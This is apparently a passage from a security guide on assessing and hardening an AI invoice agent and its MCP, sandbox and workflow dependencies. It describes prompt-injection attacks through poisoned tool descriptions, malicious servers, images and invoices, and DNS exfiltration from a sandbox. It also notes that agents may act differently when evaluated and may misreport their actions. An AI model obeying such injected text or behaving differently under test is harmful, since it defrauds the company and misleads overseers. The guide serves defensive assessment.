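Bloom also found that AI agents install about 70 packages a month by themselves on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's. Bloom has a stake in the subject, and its figures come from large enterprises. Still, a lock file doesn't cover a new package that an agent picks in the middle of a task, because nobody knew beforehand that the agent would need it. A machine-wide delay on installing new releases would cover it, as long as the agent can't change the setting.

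## Assessing one agent from platform to dependencies

Suppose the wholesaler's developers put the invoice agent into production on AgentCore in autumn 2025 and have changed little since. AWS's starter toolkit created the agent's role. The agent does its arithmetic in a custom code interpreter and reads mail through the open-source mailbox program. It sends each finished invoice to an n8n workflow, which posts the entry to the accounting system. Other departments use the same n8n server for payroll and the web shop.

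An assessor who looked at each part separately would underestimate the danger, because the parts share credentials. The mailbox program runs as a local process in the agent's virtual machine, so it can use the agent's AWS role. The developers also gave that role to the interpreter.

### The profile before and after hardening

The first table describes the agent as the developers left it. Most entries are product defaults, but the shared n8n server and the powerful mailbox password are shortcuts the developers took.

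| Field | Runtime | Code sandbox | Mail server | Workflow tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Toolkit's role; old metadata service still on | Same role | Can use the agent's role | One n8n server for all departments |
| Permissions | Wildcards over memories, interpreters, images and agents | Same as the runtime | Read, send and delete in the whole mailbox | Full rights in accounting, payroll and web shop |
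| Network egress | Open internet | S3 only | Open internet | Open internet and internal network |
| Stored data | Supplier notes | Invoice text during a session | Mailbox password in a settings file | All credentials and the master key |
| Dependencies | Packages without fixed versions | AWS's preinstalled packages | Main package pinned, the rest not | n8n 1.x with community nodes |
| Logging | Model and tool calls | Creation, but not use | None | Workflow runs |
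| Who patches | AWS, and the wholesaler for its packages | AWS | The maintainer, then the wholesaler | The wholesaler |

The second table shows the same agent after hardening.

| Field | Runtime | Code sandbox | Mail server | Workflow tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its own narrow role; new metadata service only | No role | Separate container without a cloud role | n8n Cloud account for invoices, with two editors |
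| Permissions | Its own memory, one model, two tools | None | Read one folder | Create draft ledger entries |
| Network egress | Model, mail server and n8n only | None, with DNS lookups blocked | Mail host only | n8n controls it |
| Stored data | Supplier notes, with an expiry date | Invoice text during a session | Password for one folder | One accounting credential, held by n8n |
| Dependencies | Lock file and three-day release delay | AWS's preinstalled packages | Frozen packages, checked nightly for flaws | Built-in nodes only |
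| Logging | Full traces and a daily copy of the tool list | Use as well as creation | Every call with its arguments | Workflow runs, compared with the ledger |
| Who patches | AWS and a named developer | AWS | The same developer | n8n, with the developer checking for updates |

In Sandbox mode, removing the sandbox's role would not be enough, because a malicious script could include the attacker's own storage credentials and use them to reach S3. The hardened interpreter therefore uses VPC mode in a network with no outbound route, along with the DNS firewall that Gebala's retest showed to be necessary.

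The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) recommends using local MCP servers for private data to reduce leaks, sandboxing tools, and sending outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy. If the wholesaler uses a local server, it should also follow the other two recommendations, because a local server keeps the mail away from another company but runs a stranger's code alongside the wholesaler's own credentials.

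After moving to n8n Cloud, the wholesaler can no longer filter the workflow tool's outgoing traffic, which is the move's only drawback in the second table.

### What an attacker could do from each part

| Part under the attacker's control | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Read invoices, mail, software images and other agents' memories; change those memories and run code in any interpreter; send data anywhere | Read the invoice folder and its own notes; change those notes and create draft entries; send data only to the model, mail server and n8n |
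| Code sandbox | Read and change whatever the role allows; send data to S3 storage | Read the current invoice; return false totals; send nothing else |
| Mail server | Everything listed for the runtime, plus delete mail and send it in the wholesaler's name | Read the invoice folder; give the agent false invoices; send nothing outside the mail host and the agent |
| Workflow tool | Read every stored credential; change ledger entries, bank details and payroll; send data anywhere | Read invoice data and one credential; create false draft entries; send those data anywhere |

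Before hardening, an attacker gains more by compromising the mailbox program than by compromising the agent it serves, although the program may be the work of a single volunteer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six agencies from five countries, describes a similar danger in a hypothetical scenario. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's rights and approves payments. The logs look normal because the attacker made every change under the agent's identity.

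After hardening, an attacker in any of the four parts can still cause a false ledger entry. No permission setting can prevent this, because making entries is the agent's job. A spending limit inside the n8n workflow would help against a misled model, but not against someone who controls n8n. The accounting system should therefore provide the final check by holding each entry as a draft until an employee approves it and taking bank details only from its own supplier records. Someone approving several hundred invoices a week will miss a few, so the system should also flag new suppliers and unusual amounts.

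### What each assessment method can establish

A configuration review compares the deployed settings with the profile. The assessor reads the role's policy, the network modes, the rights behind each credential and the list of people who can edit workflows. This takes little time and would find nearly everything in the first table. But it can't show that a setting does what its name suggests. Before April 2026, for example, an assessor could have approved AgentCore's Sandbox mode even though it let data out through DNS.

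A live test checks whether the settings isolate the sandbox. In the sandbox, the assessor runs harmless code that looks up a name under the wholesaler's own domain, tries to connect to an outside server and requests credentials from the metadata service. If the lookup reaches the wholesaler's name server, code in the sandbox can send data out through DNS. A failed attempt is weaker evidence because it rules out only the route tested, and only at the time of the test. These tests should use invented data and stay within the wholesaler's own account.

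Inventories help when news of a compromised package breaks. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of components, their versions and their dependencies. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) describes AI bills of materials, which add models, datasets, prompts and settings. With an SBOM, the wholesaler could have found out within minutes whether it had a malicious LiteLLM version. But the list has to match what is installed now. For Corelight's supposedly pinned MCP server, an inventory from Monday could have been wrong by Wednesday. An inventory also doesn't show whether a component is safe, and customers can't list the components inside a hosted platform unless the provider discloses them.

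Static scanners search code for known weaknesses without running it. They use few enough resources to run on every release, but their findings need checking by hand. In Kraishan's census, for example, precision for command injection was low. Static scanners also can't confirm that the operator of a remote server runs the code it has published.

In a red-team exercise, testers attack the agent as an outsider would. For the wholesaler, they could send invoices with hidden instructions telling the agent to add a harmless marker to the ledger. One success proves the attack works, but failures are harder to interpret because a model may respond differently each time. If 30 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, since an attack that works 9.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 30 times in a row. Ruling out a success rate above 1% with the same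 confidence takes about 300 failures in a row. The result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so the test invoices should look like ordinary ones.

Provider attestations are certificates or audit reports from an outside examiner. They are often the only evidence about parts that customers can't inspect, such as the inside of Microsoft Foundry. But Errico and colleagues point out that the two main international standards, ISO 27001 for information security and ISO 42001 for AI management, contain no specific controls for MCP, agent logins or the monitoring of tool calls. A certificate also doesn't cover the role that the wholesaler gave its own agent. The useful details are the services and period the audit covered and the exceptions the auditor found.

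### MCP Pitfall Lab: a controlled test

Hao and Tan's test system shows what a more rigorous version of this work looks like. They built three small workflows, for email, documents and cryptocurrency, and deliberately included six common developer mistakes:

- writing policy into a tool's description, such as an instruction to always send results to a certain address
- accepting any text in a sensitive field, such as a recipient
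- passing one tool's output to another without checks
- letting text from an image steer a later tool call
- keeping no usable log
- relying on the agent to restrict itself, without checks on the server

The researchers attacked these workflows through poisoned tool descriptions, malicious servers and images containing instructions. They used 12 templates for each combination of workflow and attack, which gave 108 test cases. Each case had a simple version and a version that combined several tricks, and they ran every version three times. This gave 648 runs for each of four models, or 2,592 in total, of which 2,579 finished without a technical error.

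A separate program checked whether each attack had succeeded, using the recorded protocol messages and the final state of the system, because an agent's own account of its actions can be wrong. An attack counted as successful only if the record linked the malicious input to an unauthorized action or to protected data reaching the attacker.

Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of completed runs. Attacks using images succeeded most often, at 38.7%, followed by malicious servers at 34.5% and poisoned descriptions at 22.6%. The combined attacks succeeded less often than the simple ones, 27.3% compared with 36.5%. Hao and Tan suggest that an attack with more steps has more chances to fail.

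The 31.9% can't serve as an estimate for the wholesaler's agent. The servers had planted mistakes, and the models came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, which are far behind current ones. The comparison between original and hardened servers is more useful. The fixes took an average of 27 lines of code per server and consisted mainly of lists of allowed destinations, server-side checks and better logs. A static analyzer that had found 29 problems then found none. The results of actual attacks were less tidy:

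| Workflow | Attack success before | Attack success after | Residual-risk score before | Residual-risk score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 75.0% | 50.0% | 19.67 | 8.68 |
| Email | 33.3% | 0% | 10.50 | 4.20 |
| Documents | 8.3% | 25.0% | 15.75 | 5.40 |

After hardening, the document workflow's risk score fell by two thirds, but its attack success rate tripled. The increase may be due to chance, since the percentages are consistent with 36 runs of each version, which would mean three successful attacks before hardening and nine after. But attacks also succeeded in half of the test runs on the cryptocurrency server, which had passed the static analysis with no findings. An assessor who relied on that analysis would have approved the server.

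The score multiplies a server's exposure (how much sensitive functionality it offers) by the share that no control covers. Hao and Tan chose the weights by hand and say they still need to calibrate them against real outcomes.

The score comes from the researchers' proposed "semantic" bill of materials for MCP servers, an inventory of the tool descriptions, sensitive parameters, checks and logging that ordinary SBOMs leave out. The idea is sound because the model acts on those descriptions, but the automatic check built on it needs work. It caught all 12 planted mistakes it was meant to find, but also raised 9 false alarms in the 12 cases without one, so it did little better than flagging everything. For the wholesaler, the daily comparison of tool lists provides much of the benefit.

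In a smaller experiment that applies directly to scanned invoices, researchers hid a destination in an image, and the agent sent its message there in all five runs. After hardening, the agent still read the image and sent the message in all five runs, but never to the attacker's destination. The wholesaler can likewise let an invoice supply the amount but never the account to pay.

### Why a CVSS score says little about an agent's credentials

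A CVSS base score does not reflect which credentials a particular customer has stored. A flaw that exposes the mailbox program's memory would have the same base score before and after hardening, even though it could expose a role with access to every agent in the account before hardening and only the password to one folder afterwards. Customers can adjust the score for their own environment, but advisories and scanners usually show the base score.

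OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, has proposed a separate score for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to March 19. It starts from a CVSS version 4 score and adds to it according to how the agent works:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

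final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if an exploit has been demonstrated and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak protection to 0.67 for strong protection.

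Suppose the mailbox program has a flaw with a score of 6.0 and a public demonstration. Before hardening, the invoice agent plausibly gets 1 each for autonomy, tools, language, unpredictability, memory and self-modification (because it runs code it writes), 0.5 each for context and opacity, and 0 for the other two factors. The sum is 7, so the uplift is 4 × 0.7 × 0.97, or about 2.7, and the final score is 8.7, which is high. Hardening might reduce autonomy, tools and unpredictability to 0.5 each. With partial mitigation, the final score is then (6 + 4 × 0.55 × 0.97) × 0.83, or about 6.8, which is medium.

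This is an improvement, but it still barely measures credentials. The tools factor has only three levels, so an agent that already gets a 1 could also receive the payroll password without its score changing. The identity factor measures whether an agent can switch roles, not how powerful its role is, so the starter toolkit's role gets a 0 for being fixed, despite its wildcards.

The formula also rarely helps an assessor decide which of one agent's flaws to fix first. If two flaws have the same ten factors, threat level and mitigations, the one with the higher CVSS score always ranks higher, or ties if every value is at its maximum. The order can change when the assessor compares different agents. Strong mitigation multiplies the score by 0.67, which lowers even a 10 to 6.7, a medium score. An assessor can also count one fix twice, once in the factors and once as mitigation. OWASP calls the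 0.67 multiplier provisional and tells users not to average scores or read much into decimals.

It advises that when a minor flaw scores high because of the agent around it, restricting the agent does more good than patching the flaw. This advice is useful even without the arithmetic. For the wholesaler, listing beside each flaw the credentials within reach and what they permit would be more informative than either number.

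### What OWASP, NIST and government agencies ask for

OWASP has two different top-ten lists for agents, so a consultant who claims to have covered "the OWASP top ten" should say which one. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) announced one in December 2025. The scoring project has its own list of ten core risks, with an appendix that matches the two lists. The first entry in the project's list, tool misuse, covers much of what can go wrong with MCP, including impostor servers and servers open to everyone on the local network. It calls for a complete inventory of tools and an emergency stop that works without the agent's cooperation. The wholesaler could build such a stop by preparing to revoke the agent's role and its access to n8n.

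VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* summarizes another OWASP document as questions any assessor can ask: which agent owns each credential, which tools that agent can use, and who can shut it down.

NIST, the US standards agency, offers less so far. An assessor can use its general catalog of security controls, but NIST has no finished checklist for agents. It is preparing "overlays", which adapt the catalog to particular kinds of systems. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* lists one for single agents, which would suit the invoice agent, and another for groups of agents. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, both were still only proposed in October 2026, when the project took its new name to comply with a presidential order. The only outline NIST offered for review was for predictive AI. According to the law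 firm Pillsbury, a separate NIST initiative covers agent identity, testing and assurance.

The joint government guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, is the most demanding. The agencies ask for minimal permissions, approved lists of tools and versions, SBOMs, red teaming and phased deployment. They also tell organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" but don't define that limit. Drafting ledger entries for an employee to approve might qualify, but posting them directly probably wouldn't, because the agencies' cautionary example is a procurement agent.

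The agencies' advice on human approval also varies. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals to have a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions in general. The July advice is more practical for an agent that works at dawn, but the wholesaler must decide which actions are high-impact.

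OWASP and the joint guidance disagree about adding agents. The guidance recommends separate agents for different functions and a second agent to check new tasks against policy. OWASP's formula raises an agent's risk score if it works with even one or two others, unless the assessor also counts the arrangement as mitigation. Both views have some merit, since a second agent may catch a mistake but may also accept the same false invoice. A fixed rule in the accounting system avoids the problem.

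The NSA's May 2026 guidance is the most specific about MCP. The agency asks companies to log every tool call with its parameters and the identities involved, keep an inventory of servers and versions, and scan their networks for unapproved servers. It correctly warns that an approved server can often change its abilities without a new approval. Some of its criticism concerns sessions, which the July specification removed. Companies will also find it hard to sign individual messages on their own, as the NSA advises, because the software at both ends has to support the signatures.

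None of these documents sets a pass mark. They recommend regular red teaming but don't specify how many attacks to try, how many may succeed or how soon to repeat the exercise. The wholesaler should write down its own answers before testing, so that the results don't influence them.

### The order of work when time is short

If the wholesaler can spare one developer for a week, this order makes sense:

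1. Turn on the missing logs. This takes minutes, and nobody can recover records of last month's activity later.
2. List every credential that the agent, its tools and n8n hold. Check the installed versions against known malicious releases and exploited flaws, and replace any credential that one of them may have exposed.
3. Cut permissions. Remove the sandbox's role, replace the toolkit's role, and take payroll and the web shop off the n8n server that handles invoices.
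4. Close the ways in for strangers. Update n8n, require a login on its webhook and turn off the old metadata service.
5. Restrict outgoing traffic, then run the live tests.
6. Freeze the mailbox program's packages and save its tool list.
7. Send the red team's invoices.

Permissions come before the flaws that let outsiders in because a role with fewer permissions limits the damage from every flaw, including undiscovered ones. However, if attackers are already exploiting a flaw against a server on the public internet, the developer should fix it on the first day. Red teaming comes last because an earlier exercise would mostly find problems that a configuration review can find with less effort.

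### When to assess the agent again

In the joint guidance's procurement scenario, the company checked the agent's permissions only when it first deployed it. The wholesaler should repeat the relevant part of the assessment when any of the following happens:

- The model, the agent's instructions or a platform default changes.
- Someone adds a tool or credential, or a server's tool list or host changes.
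- The agent starts to accept a new kind of input, such as photographs of invoices.
- A supplier reports a flaw or break-in, even if it has already fixed the problem.
- The mailbox program gets a new maintainer, or the developer responsible for updates leaves.
- The agent gains more independence, for example permission to post small invoices without approval.

Most of these events require a few hours' work. A new mail tool means rechecking the mail server's column and rerunning the test invoices, while a new model means rerunning the test invoices but not another network review. Some changes happen without an announcement, so the wholesaler should also repeat the configuration review and live tests every three months.
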